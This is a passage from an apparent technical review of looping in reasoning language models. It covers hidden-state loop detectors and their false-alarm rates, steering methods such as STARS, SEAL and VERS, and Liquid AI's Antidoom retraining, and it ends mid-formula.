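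The sum starts at 0 and grows whenever a score exceeds the reference value $r$. It shrinks when a score is below $r$ but never falls below 0, so a long stretch of normal reasoning can't push it so low that a later change is missed. The alarm goes off when the sum has been above a threshold $h$ for $p$ sentences in a row.

Suppose that $r = -0.2$, $h = 1$ and $p = 2$, and that the scores rise as follows.

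| Sentence | Score $x_i$ | $x_i - r$ | Running sum $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The sum passes 1 at the fourth sentence and is still above it at the fifth, so the alarm comes at the fifth.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on LoopBench with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces per model. They counted a detection only if the alarm came before the loop onset, and they averaged the lead time over these detections.

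| Model | Loops detected early | False alarms on normal traces | Lead time in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 1,872 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 1,865 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 1,456 |

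So something in the hidden states changes well before the wording repeats, often by 40 sentences or more. Requiring several sentences above the threshold prevents many false alarms. If a single sentence is enough, Phi-4-reasoning's false alarms rise from 28% to 62%, while early detections rise only from 74% to 84%.

The false-alarm rates are oddly high given how Duan and colleagues describe the threshold. They calibrated $h$ on 50 held-out normal traces per model, setting it to between one and two times the largest sum they saw. If new normal traces resemble those 50, each has about a 1 in 51 chance, or 2%, of exceeding that largest sum. The measured rates are more than ten times higher. Either the test traces differed from the calibration traces or the thresholds were lower than the description implies.

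The choice of $r$ may also make the detector respond partly to the length of a trace. Duan and colleagues set $r$ to the average score of normal traces, so in normal reasoning the scores push the sum up as much as down. Since the sum can't go below 0, it tends to drift upwards. If the scores are independent, its typical peak grows with the square root of the number of sentences, so a normal trace four times as long will peak about twice as high. Any fixed threshold will eventually produce a false alarm. The usual remedy is to set $r$ between the normal average and the average before a loop, which pulls the sum back towards 0 during normal reasoning.

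#### What false alarms cost

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common loops are. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the detector has a 74% early detection rate and a 24% false alarm rate. At temperature 0.6, the model's rate of statement loops was 44.86% on LoopBench and 6.67% (two of 30 problems) on AIME 2025. The next table applies the detector's rates to 1,000 traces from each benchmark. It is only an illustration, because the detector's rates were measured with greedy decoding.

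| Per 1,000 traces | LoopBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that loop | 449 | 67 |
| Correct early alarms | 332 | 49 |
| Normal traces | 551 | 933 |
| False alarms | 132 | 224 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 72% | 18% |

On ordinary contest problems, more than four in five alarms would be false. To bring the share of correct alarms back to 72%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 24% to about 2%.

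A false alarm does little harm if the software then lets the model continue with a hint, as Word Salad Chopper does. But if the software tells the model to answer immediately, it could end a line of reasoning that was about to succeed.

The early alarm also saves little more than its lead time, because a program that only reads the text can stop a loop after a few copies. In the AIME column, 49 early alarms at 1,664 tokens each save about 82,000 tokens, but false alarms interrupt 224 healthy traces. That is around 370 tokens saved per healthy trace interrupted, which is not worthwhile if the interruptions lose even a few correct answers.

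### Predicting failure from the first few hundred tokens

Duan and colleagues looked for a warning shortly before the loop, while Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), from the University of Maryland and SAP Labs, tried to find one near the beginning of the trace. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, they gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. They counted a trace as non-convergent if the model had not ended its reasoning within that limit. This category is broader than loops, because it also includes slow traces that might have finished with more tokens.

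In the first run, 43.5% of the traces did not converge. Only 11.5% of these gave a correct answer, compared with 96.5% of those that did converge. The researchers then repeated the run while recording hidden states, and 38% of the traces did not converge. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the outcome from the hidden state at one token. For comparison, they trained a second one on seven features that don't require hidden states, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the share of repeated two- and three-word sequences.

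At token 150, layer 20 of the model's 28 layers had the highest AUC, 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across the five test folds. In a separate test, the hidden-state probe beat the comparison features at eight of nine positions between tokens 50 and 300. Its largest lead was at token 50, with 0.615 against 0.541. The average lead was 0.035. A permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a lead at least that large, gave p = 0.063, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

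Oladri and colleagues describe the signal as real but modest, and too weak for practical use. Even this may overstate it, because they replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so 0.45 became 0.55. With 40 traces in each fold, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.08. If they adjusted each fold separately, random guessing would average about 0.58, and the best of the 28 layers reached only slightly higher, at 0.608. They adjusted the comparison features' AUCs in the same way, so the probe's lead of 0.035 over them is more informative than either AUC alone.

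Problem difficulty predicts the outcome better than the probe does. AIME problems get harder from the first to the fifteenth. In the first run, 41 of the 87 non-convergent traces came from the last five problems of an exam, compared with 18 of the 113 convergent ones. A rule that predicts failure for those problems and success for all others has an AUC of about 0.66. The probe could therefore get its score by detecting difficulty in the hidden states, even if they contain no specific sign of looping.

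A probe also can't fully predict from the first 50 tokens whether the model will finish, because those tokens don't always determine the outcome. Both runs used greedy decoding, but 113 traces converged in the first and 124 in the second, so the outcome changed for at least 11 problems.

*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found an apparently much stronger signal even earlier, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Linear classifiers used the hidden state at that token to classify questions as solved or unsolved, with 96.7% to 98.9% accuracy on four reasoning models. But the questions came from several contests, including the fairly easy AMC and the much harder HMMT, and a classifier can do well on such a mixture by distinguishing between the contests. Zhang, Fu and colleagues warn that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. Their high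 accuracy and the low AUC in the AIME study may differ mainly because AIME problems are more alike.

### Comparison with detectors that read only the text

A probe needs access to the model's internals and has to be trained for each model. A program that searches for repeated text needs neither, so it is a baseline the probe should beat. Few of the loop studies have compared the two.

Word Salad Chopper's probe can't be more accurate than the text rule that produced its labels. Xie and colleagues justify the probe by its speed. They consider the rule too slow to run during generation because it has to send each chunk through an embedding model and compare it with earlier ones. That is debatable, since the embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has only about 23 million parameters. Encoding a chunk of 50 tokens with it takes less arithmetic than generating one token with a 7B model. With a window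 of 100 chunks, the number of comparisons per chunk is also limited.

Duan and colleagues attribute the early signal to a surge of sentences that begin with words such as "But" and "Wait", but they include no text baseline. Such a baseline could count these words and feed the count into the same running sum. If it did as well as the classifier, the hidden states would add nothing to the prediction.

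#### A test with the same false-alarm rate for every detector

The best comparison so far, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), uses instruction-tuned models rather than reasoning models. It draws on ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, sampled from Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The loops arose naturally, so they were rare, occurring in 3.2% to 8.6% of responses in the main test set. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses that reached the limit, and human reviewers checked every label in the test sets. The paper places the onset of a loop at the first token of the first copy, before any repetition is visible.

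The researchers trained linear probes to start responding 256 tokens before a loop begins. They compared the probes with six simple rules, setting every threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses triggered an alarm. The table compares the basic probe with one of the best text rules, which measures how many of the latest tokens repeat earlier ones. "Chance" is the result for alarms at random positions.

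| Model | Looping tokens flagged: probe / text rule | First alarm before the onset: probe / text rule / chance | Median first alarm: probe / text rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 87% / 91% | 66% / 27% / 25% | 172 tokens before / 230 after |
| Llama | 64% / 87% | 59% / 36% / 34% | 137 tokens before / 262 after |
| Mistral | 57% / 92% | 26% / 20% / 17% | 108 tokens after / 301 after |

The text rule detected loops in progress better than the probe on all three models, raising an alarm on almost every loop. A second probe, which uses more compute and runs the text through a specially trained copy of the lower layers, flagged more of the loop than the text rule on Apertus and Llama, but not on Mistral.

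For early warning, the probe clearly outperforms the text rule on Apertus and Llama, which is barely better than chance there. This is partly because the onset is defined as the first copy, and a text rule can't respond to the loop itself until the second copy begins. But that doesn't explain how the probe could respond before the first copy, so on these two models it seems to pick up something the text rule doesn't.

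The probes may be detecting the length of the response. De Negri and colleagues note that on Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a long response is already more likely to be looping. The probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses as these got longer. A rule that raises an alarm when a response outlasts 95% of healthy ones would show how much of the probes' lead comes from length, but none of the six baselines is such a rule. The attention-based classifier in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* may also rely on length. Zhang and colleagues report that it sorts traces into their four reasoning states with an average score of 89.8%, but one of its three inputs is the logarithm of the number of tokens so far.

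The probe's advantage also shrank on prompts from two sources absent from its training data, where its first alarm came before the onset in only 20% of Llama's loops and 12% of Mistral's. Loops are so rare that even a 5% false-alarm rate is high. For every 1,000 responses from Apertus in the main test, the basic probe would flag 32 loops and about 54 healthy responses.

These results also explain why a near-perfect AUC is so uninformative. De Negri and colleagues included a rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the limit. Its AUC for telling looping responses from healthy ones was 0.999, as high as that of the best probes, although it can't flag a loop until the budget is used up.

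Stopping at the text rule's first alarm would avoid about 93% of the tokens wasted in a typical loop on Apertus. The median loop ran for about 3,280 tokens until the limit, and the median first alarm came 230 tokens after the onset. The share avoided would be higher for a reasoning model with a budget of 30,000 tokens. The software can also delete the repeated text before the model continues, so a late alarm need not leave the context full of copies.

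#### Semantic repetition

Hidden states might be more useful for semantic repetition, where a search for exact copies finds nothing. In the study by Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, many of the repetitive traces kept returning to an answer in different words. GPT-5.4-mini, which read the text without training examples, was right 51.5% of the time, while probes on the hidden states were right at least 82.5% of the time.

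This comparison between text and hidden states isn't fair, though. GPT-5.4 had produced the labels from the same text, so the text contained everything needed to reproduce them. But the probes could learn GPT-5.4's labelling criteria from about 4,950 labelled examples, while GPT-5.4-mini had none. A small text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline.

*Stop Before You Fail* compares a text monitor with a hidden-state monitor, but for detecting unsolved questions rather than loops. The text monitor tracks how often the model uses confident and uncertain phrases. On three of the four models it identified every unsolved question without lowering accuracy, but on R1-0528-Qwen3-8B it identified only 63%, against 98% for the hidden-state monitor. The hidden-state monitor usually saved more tokens because it acts before the reasoning starts. With QwQ-32B and a limit of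 4,096 tokens, unsolved questions took an average of 262 tokens with the hidden-state monitor and 1,828 with the text monitor. With gpt-oss-20B, the text monitor saved more, because the model often began reasoning again despite the instruction to stop.

No one has yet compared probes and text rules at the same false-alarm rate on natural loops in reasoning models. The result could differ from the one for instruction-tuned models, because reasoning traces contain more repetition even when they aren't looping, so a text rule would raise more false alarms.

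### Correlation and cause

Even if a probe outperforms every text rule, it may be reading a by-product of the loop or of whatever led to it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined this question for wrong answers. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. On 200 new problems from MATH-500, its AUC was 0.95 for the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state after the first reasoning step was enough for an AUC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the words in that step reached only 0.59. (Word frequencies are a weak baseline, since they can't reveal a wrong calculation.)

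Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the reasoning. Removing the probe's "error direction" from the hidden states changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Choosing the solution with the lowest probe error score out of twelve gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Mixing the model's hidden states in equal parts with those from a correct trace lowered its accuracy from 65% to 0%. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal.

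The experiments support the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown the signal to be causal. A hidden state also encodes the current sentence, the variable names and much else, so replacing half of it with a state from another trace would probably ruin the output whether or not the error signal matters. One of the gentler tests suggests that the signal may be causal after all. On a small set of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved only some of the time, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, though with so few problems this could be luck.

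Yuan and colleagues also controlled for problem difficulty by sampling several traces for the same problem and comparing the probe's scores for right and wrong ones. Wrong traces scored higher in most of the instruction-tuned models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model, the difference was not significant, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces. For that model, the probe may mostly be measuring problem difficulty. In their loop studies, Duan and colleagues and Oladri and colleagues could not make this comparison because they used greedy decoding and had a single trace per problem.

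A probe may detect a signal after a loop begins because the text is repeating, or before it begins because the model is stuck on a hard problem. In either case, removing the signal would leave the cause in place. Alternatively, the hidden states the probe detects may help produce the loop, in which case changing them during generation should prevent it. An operator who only wants to stop loops can use the detector without knowing which explanation is right, but steering along the probe's direction will work only if the signal is part of the cause.

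## Steering a model out of a loop or towards shorter reasoning

Researchers use "steering" for two techniques. One uses software to check the hidden states for suspicious patterns and insert a sentence into the trace when it finds one. The other changes the hidden states directly by adding a steering vector. Studies of both mostly report accuracy and average length, but average length can fall even if no loops end.

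Suppose nine of ten traces finish after 3,000 tokens and the tenth loops until it reaches a limit of 30,000, so the average is 5,700. A method that halves the length of the nine finished traces lowers the average by 24% and leaves the loop rate at 10%. A method that only stops the looping trace, at 3,000 tokens, lowers the average by 47%. To tell the two apart, we need to know how many traces loop or hit the limit.

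### STARS

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) introduced a method called STARS in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*. It is meant to stop a model from checking an answer over and over, and from sticking to the familiar version of a problem when the question has changed it. While the model writes, STARS runs up to three tests on the hidden states of one layer.

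It begins by looking for a spike, a large change in the hidden state from one token to the next relative to the length of the earlier state:

$$S_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

A value of $S$ is a spike if it exceeds the median by more than a multiple of the typical deviation from the median. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the threshold is 1.509, so the change has to be more than about one and a half times as long as the earlier state.

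At each spike, STARS checks whether the hidden state has reversed direction. It compares the latest change, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, with the one before:

$$c_t = \cos(v_t, v_{t-1})$$

A value below −0.2 counts as a reversal, which about 22% of spikes meet. STARS stores the hidden state at every reversal and compares each new one with those already stored:

$$\rho_t = \max_k \cos(h_t, h_k)$$

If the highest similarity is above 0.9, STARS classifies the model as having returned to an earlier state. It then inserts "Wait. This line of thinking is looping" and a request for a simpler way to look at the problem. Otherwise it inserts "Wait. I am shifting my reasoning" and a request to check the new direction against the question.

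STARS therefore uses the activations only to detect the problem. It responds by adding ordinary text, which the model reads like the rest of its trace. It doesn't edit hidden states and, unlike Word Salad Chopper, doesn't delete the text that led to the alarm.

#### What the tests detect

Lee and colleagues examined 151 spikes by hand, from the three traces with the most spikes for each model. They judged 110 of them (72.8%) to be harmless transitions, such as the start of a calculation. The other 41 (27.2%) came with hesitation, redundant self-correction or repetition. Spike size didn't distinguish the two groups, which is why STARS applies further tests. The researchers don't report how many of the 41 those tests identify. Traces chosen for having many spikes also may not be typical.

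In the reversal test, a cosine of −0.2 is poor evidence that the reasoning has changed direction, because the state $h_{t-1}$ enters one change with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, which pushes the cosine below zero. Three equally long states at right angles to one another give a cosine of exactly −0.5 without any reversal.

On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, STARS tests for a return to an earlier state by comparing hidden states at layer 2. These probably still depend mostly on the current token and its neighbours, so a high similarity may only mean that the same word has come up again.

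#### Accuracy and length

The main experiments used each model's default sampling settings, a limit of about 32,000 tokens and five runs per problem. ConditionedMath has 52 problems with an unusual added condition. The middle figure in each cell is for a version of STARS that reacts to reversals but doesn't check for a return to an earlier state.

| Model and test | Accuracy: unsteered / no recurrence check / full STARS | Average tokens, in the same order |
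|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ConditionedMath | 46.5% / 51.5% / 53.1% | 11,371 / 9,499 / 9,018 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 22.7% / 23.3% / 27.3% | 16,192 / 15,387 / 14,708 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ConditionedMath | 48.1% / 53.5% / 54.6% | 9,825 / 8,526 / 8,474 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 39.3% / 38.7% / 43.3% | 14,060 / 13,820 / 12,241 or 14,179 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, ConditionedMath | 56.5% / 55.8% / 58.9% | 12,630 / 12,740 / 12,924 |
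| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 70.7% / 71.3% / 77.3% | 21,064 / 21,876 / 21,069 |

(The paper gives two different lengths for the 7B model on AIME 2025, so it is unclear whether STARS shortened those traces.)

STARS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy on all six benchmarks but didn't shorten its traces. Across six benchmarks and three models, STARS had the best or joint-best accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons with unsteered generation and two other methods, DEER and ConCISE. DEER stops the reasoning once the model's confidence in a trial answer is high enough, and ConCISE rewrites hesitant steps in a more confident tone. ConCISE saved far more tokens than STARS. On AIME 2025, its finished traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 7,240 tokens, with an accuracy of 74.7%. Even counting the text it generates and then discards, about 0.6 tokens for every token it keeps, ConCISE used only a little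 over half as many tokens as STARS.

The recurrence check accounts for nearly all of the gain on AIME 2025. On ConditionedMath, the two distilled models keep most of their gain without it. Swapping the two inserted sentences, so that each appeared in the wrong situation, lowered the 7B model's accuracy on ConditionedMath only from 54.6% to 53.9%. On this test, interrupting the model seems to matter more than getting the diagnosis right. Inserting the same sentences at random points would show how much the hidden states contribute, but Lee and colleagues report no such control.

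The AIME gains also depend on the two cosine thresholds. All nine combinations tested on the 7B model beat the unsteered model on ConditionedMath, but only three did on AIME 2024, where the nine averaged 52.7%, slightly below the unsteered 53.3%. The main results use the combination that scored highest on both tests, so they probably overstate the benefit for this model.

A plain instruction can work better when the difficulty is in reading the question. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the prompt that the problem contained an unusual condition and not to overinterpret, its accuracy on ConditionedMath rose to 67.7%. The same prompt didn't help the 7B model.

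None of these results includes a loop rate, but one published trace shows STARS interrupting circular reasoning. The problem is the same eight-digit one on which the student model got stuck in the study by Pipis and colleagues. Without steering, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated 18,104 tokens and wrongly concluded that no such numbers exist. With STARS, which inserted both sentences, it reached the correct answer in 10,240 tokens. The unsteered trace also ended on its own, so the example doesn't show STARS breaking a loop that would have run to the token limit.

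### Adding a vector to the hidden states

To build a steering vector, researchers usually collect hidden states from two kinds of reasoning, average each group and take the difference. During generation, the software adds a multiple of this difference at a chosen layer:

$$v = \bar h_A - \bar h_B, \qquad h' = h + a\,v$$

Here $\bar h_A$ is the average state for the kind of reasoning to encourage, $\bar h_B$ is the average for the kind to discourage, and $a$ sets the steering strength.

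For example, suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the average state is (2, 1) before an ordinary step and (1, 3) before a "Wait". Then $v = (1, -2)$. With $a = 0.5$, steering changes a current state of (1.2, 2.6) to (1.7, 1.6).

Now suppose the model chooses between "Wait" and "So", and the logit of "Wait" minus the logit of "So" equals the second number minus the first. This difference falls from 1.4 to −0.1, so the probability of "Wait" falls from 80% to 48%. At $a = 1$, the probability would fall to 17%.

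The vector has the same effect on every state. If the model has just noticed an error and its state is (0.8, 3.4), the probability of "Wait" is 93%. At $a = 1$, steering lowers it to 40%, although this check is needed. (Real models have further layers after the edit, so the effect varies more than in this example.)

#### What the vectors contrast

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses keywords such as "Alternatively" to separate "execution" paragraphs, which advance the solution, from paragraphs that reflect on earlier steps or switch to another approach. It derives a vector by contrasting the two groups' hidden states, recorded at the blank lines between paragraphs. During generation, it adds this vector at the end of each paragraph.

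*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) compares whole solutions in 50 pairs, each with a long solution by the model and a short, mostly mathematical one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Comparing the hidden states at the final token gives a steering vector, which the paper's method, Activation-Steered Compression, adds at every generated token.

Manifold Steering, another method from 2025, starts from a similar idea. According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), the method's developers found that overthinking occupies a small subspace of the possible hidden states, and they project the steering vector onto that subspace to remove noise. The method targets overthinking in general rather than loops.

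*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers a model with a vector built from edited descriptions of its hidden states. One network describes a hidden state in words, and another rebuilds a state from a description. Vitenko took 35 points in one trace by Qwen3-1.7B where the model was about to express doubt about its work. In each description, Vitenko replaced the prediction of what comes next with a prediction that the solution continues. The vector is the average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions. VERS adds it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens, and at full strength the added vector has the same norm as the hidden state.

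| Method | Where it adds the vector | Model and decoding | Tokens saved on MATH-500 | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | End of each paragraph | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, greedy | 21% | +3.6 |
| Activation-Steered Compression | Every token | QwQ-32B, temperature 0.7 | 51% | +0.4 |
| VERS | Paragraph breaks after token 256 | Qwen3-1.7B, temperature 0.6 | 31% | −3.1 |

The rows use different models and settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Vitenko ran SEAL and VERS on the same model and 400 other MATH questions. SEAL used 16% fewer tokens and lost 1.1 points, while VERS at half strength used 30% fewer and lost 1.6.

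The result for Activation-Steered Compression may not carry over to other models. *Steer2Edit* (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and found almost no change in length or accuracy. It attributes this to the limit that Azizi and colleagues place on the steering strength so that a single edit barely alters the next-token probabilities.

### Whether shorter traces mean fewer loops

The main results for SEAL, Activation-Steered Compression and VERS are accuracy and average length, but some details hint at how they affect loops.

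SEAL looks the most promising. With greedy decoding, it raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 78.0% and cut the average length from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens. This model had the highest loop rate in the study by Pipis and colleagues, and ending some of its loops would improve both figures. Chen and colleagues write that SEAL keeps the model from getting trapped in endless rechecking, but they don't count such cases in their main results.

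Much of the gain doesn't require changing hidden states. Chen and colleagues also lowered the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which raised the 1.5B model's accuracy to 76.6%, with an average of 3,340 tokens.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that SEAL's keywords select the wrong places. They let the model continue ten times from each of 541 points where a keyword had marked a reflection or a change of approach. At 93.3% of these points, the model didn't reliably repeat the marked behavior. Steering with a vector built only from points where the behavior reliably recurred, with question-specific content also removed, gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for SEAL and 60.8% for the unsteered model.

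These tests used greedy decoding and a limit of only 4,096 tokens. A correct solution of 5,000 tokens would count as a failure, so shortening it to fit the limit would raise accuracy even without any loops.

Loops can explain very little of the saving in Vitenko's experiments. On 400 development questions, mostly grade-school problems, only 0.75% of the unsteered responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and these contained about 3% of all the tokens. VERS saved 49% of the tokens on the same questions, so nearly all of the saving came from responses that would have ended without steering.

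Steering can also cause loops. When Vitenko raised the steering strength from 1.5 to 2 on Qwen3-235B-A22B, 39% of the model's responses to competition problems reached the token limit, which Vitenko attributes to loops. Reversing the vector at full strength on Qwen3-1.7B more than tripled the average response length. The number of paragraphs expressing doubt rose from about 29 to 223 per response, and 55% of the responses reached the limit.

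Steering with this reversed vector provides the best evidence here that an internal direction can produce runaway checking. But steering this strongly may just break the model, and natural loops may not arise along the same direction.

### The loss of useful checks

Steering with a vector that suppresses doubt can remove the check that would have corrected a wrong answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that pushing a model away from overthinking without a target state can make it think too little.

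VERS lost more accuracy on harder problems. On the full GSM8K test, it used 46% fewer tokens and lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. On MATH-500, the loss grew from nothing at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. On 128 competition problems, the four Qwen3 models that Vitenko tested lost between 3.2 and 7.0 points.

Prompting the model for a concise solution without repeated calculations worked nearly as well on easy questions. On GSM8K it cut token use by 35% with almost no loss of accuracy.

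To find out how often doubt helps, Vitenko collected 1,000 unsteered traces from Qwen3-1.7B and made the model give its current answer before and after each episode of doubt.

| Answer before and after the episode | Share of 43,539 episodes |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.8% |
| Right, and unchanged | 41.4% |
| Wrong both times | 55.6% |
| Right, then wrong | 1.2% |

Useful episodes of doubt are rare, but removing even one can lead to a wrong answer. Vitenko tried to keep them by building the steering vector only from doubt that had left a right answer unchanged. This vector was almost identical to one built from useful doubt, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

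Vitenko then trained a probe to predict when a useful check was about to start and paused the steering at those points. The probe had an AUC of 0.84, but pausing at random points gave about the same accuracy and saved more tokens (29.5% against 20.1%). Useful checks followed only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. At the chosen threshold, the reported rates imply that roughly one pause in fifty came just before a useful check.

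The largest group, in which the answer was wrong both times, most resembles a loop. A stuck model would produce many such episodes, but so would a model slowly working towards the answer. Vitenko's attempts at selective steering did not address this group.

#### Steering towards correct reasoning

One could also try to steer a model directly towards correct reasoning instead of suppressing doubt. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* on a model with 3 million parameters, which is small enough to search thoroughly. They trained it on ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back to an earlier position after a dead end.

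Linear probes predicted whether a trace would end in a correct answer, with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 near the end of the trace. The researchers derived steering vectors from the probes and from differences between averages, and also optimised a vector directly to make correct answers more likely. They applied these vectors to various parts of the network and compared the answers with those of the unsteered model on the same 256 problems.

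The most successful settings for steering the attention heads corrected five wrong answers. One of these, based on averages, also made four right answers wrong, and another, based on optimisation, made three wrong. Steering all 22 attention heads along the probe directions corrected three answers and made seven right ones wrong. Steering at more points in a trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

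Nwadike and colleagues conclude that a signal can be readable from the hidden states without being useful for steering, much as Yuan and colleagues found for wrong answers in larger models. Their counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and correctness may be too broad a property for one direction. Steering might still work for getting a model out of a loop, because that is a narrower goal.

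### Steering against verbatim loops

No one seems to have published a steering vector built specifically to stop verbatim loops. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) targets these loops, but it studies the DRY sampling penalty, which changes the logits rather than the hidden states.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduced the closest steering method, State-conditioned Progress-guided Steering, in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. Its steering vectors contrast possible next steps that a language model judges to make progress with those it judges not to. On AIME 2025, the method raised the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at least once in four attempts from 46.7% to 63.3%.

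But the method steers only when the model is unusually uncertain about how to begin its next step. Duan and colleagues found that this uncertainty drops to almost zero in a loop, so the method would probably not act then. It might help earlier, while the model is still trying different ideas.

SEAL and VERS intervene only at paragraph breaks, whether or not the model is uncertain. A numerical loop that fills a single line has no paragraph breaks, so neither method would affect it. The strength of the steering vector matters for statement loops, which usually include paragraph breaks.

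Suppose the earlier 50-token loop, in which every token has a probability of 0.999, contains one paragraph break. A vector applied only at that break, lowering the logit of the next loop token by 3 relative to the alternatives, cuts that token's odds from 999:1 to about 50:1. The chance of leaving the loop rises only from 5% to 7% per pass. Greedy decoding stays in the loop unless the vector lowers the logit by more than 6.9.

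VERS may be strong enough for this. In a test at full strength, the token after a steered paragraph break was typically 793 times as probable with the vector as without it. The same increase would raise an alternative with a probability of 0.1% to 79%. But Vitenko measured this on ordinary reasoning, and in a loop the vector might raise the probability of a different token or have less effect.

Even when steering gets a model out of a loop, the repeated text stays in the context and can cause the model to loop again. LoopGuard removed such text from the cache and still had to intervene several times per response.

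Researchers could test steering directly by taking traces that are already looping and letting the model continue each one with the steering vector, with a random vector of the same length, and with no vector. They would then count how many continuations finish and how many of those are correct.

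## Retraining the first token of a loop

An operator has to apply sampling penalties and steering to every response as the model writes it, whereas retraining changes the model's weights once. In July 2026 Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, released a retraining method called Antidoom. It finds the token that starts a loop and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that position.

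### Collecting the training examples

Liquid AI first has the model answer prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature. A program finds the loops with the company's four-repeat rule, then goes back to the first token of the first repeat. It uses the model's own probabilities at that position to find alternatives, filters out short tokens and symbols, and keeps up to 20 plausible ones. Each training example consists of the text up to that position, the original token as the rejected one, and the alternatives as the chosen ones.

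In the invented statement loop about 17 × 24, the repeating unit is "17 × 24 is 408. Wait, let me check the multiplication." The first copy stays in the context. The rejected token is the "17" that starts the second copy, and the chosen tokens might include "The", "We" and "Since".

Liquid AI stops collecting at 20,000 examples. For an early checkpoint of its own LFM2.5-2.6B model, collection took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took another hour or two on one GPU. Before training, Liquid AI also balances the examples so that a few tokens such as "Wait", "So" and "the" don't dominate, because suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse.

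*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, uses the same method and reports more of the settings. An alternative had to be among the 20 most probable tokens and at least 1% as probable as the most probable remaining one. Every chosen token was therefore already plausible under the model, but nobody checked whether any of them led to a correct answer.

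### The training objective

The usual way to train a model on preferences is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares a chosen response with a rejected response to the same prompt. The loss in *DeLoop* (2026), which uses DPO to stop agents from repeating actions, can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(d^+ - d^-)}\right)$$

Here $d^+$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, $d^-$ is the same change for the rejected response, and $\beta$ sets how close the model must stay to the original. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that this loss treats all the tokens of a rejected response alike. If a response reasons well for 3,000 tokens and then loops for 5,000, DPO lowers the probability of the good reasoning as well as the loop.

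Antidoom uses final token preference optimization (FTPO) instead, which trains only the last position of an unfinished text. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed it to rid models of stock phrases. For each chosen token $c$, let $\Delta_c = u_c - u_r$ be its lead in logits over the rejected token $r$. The preference part of the loss is

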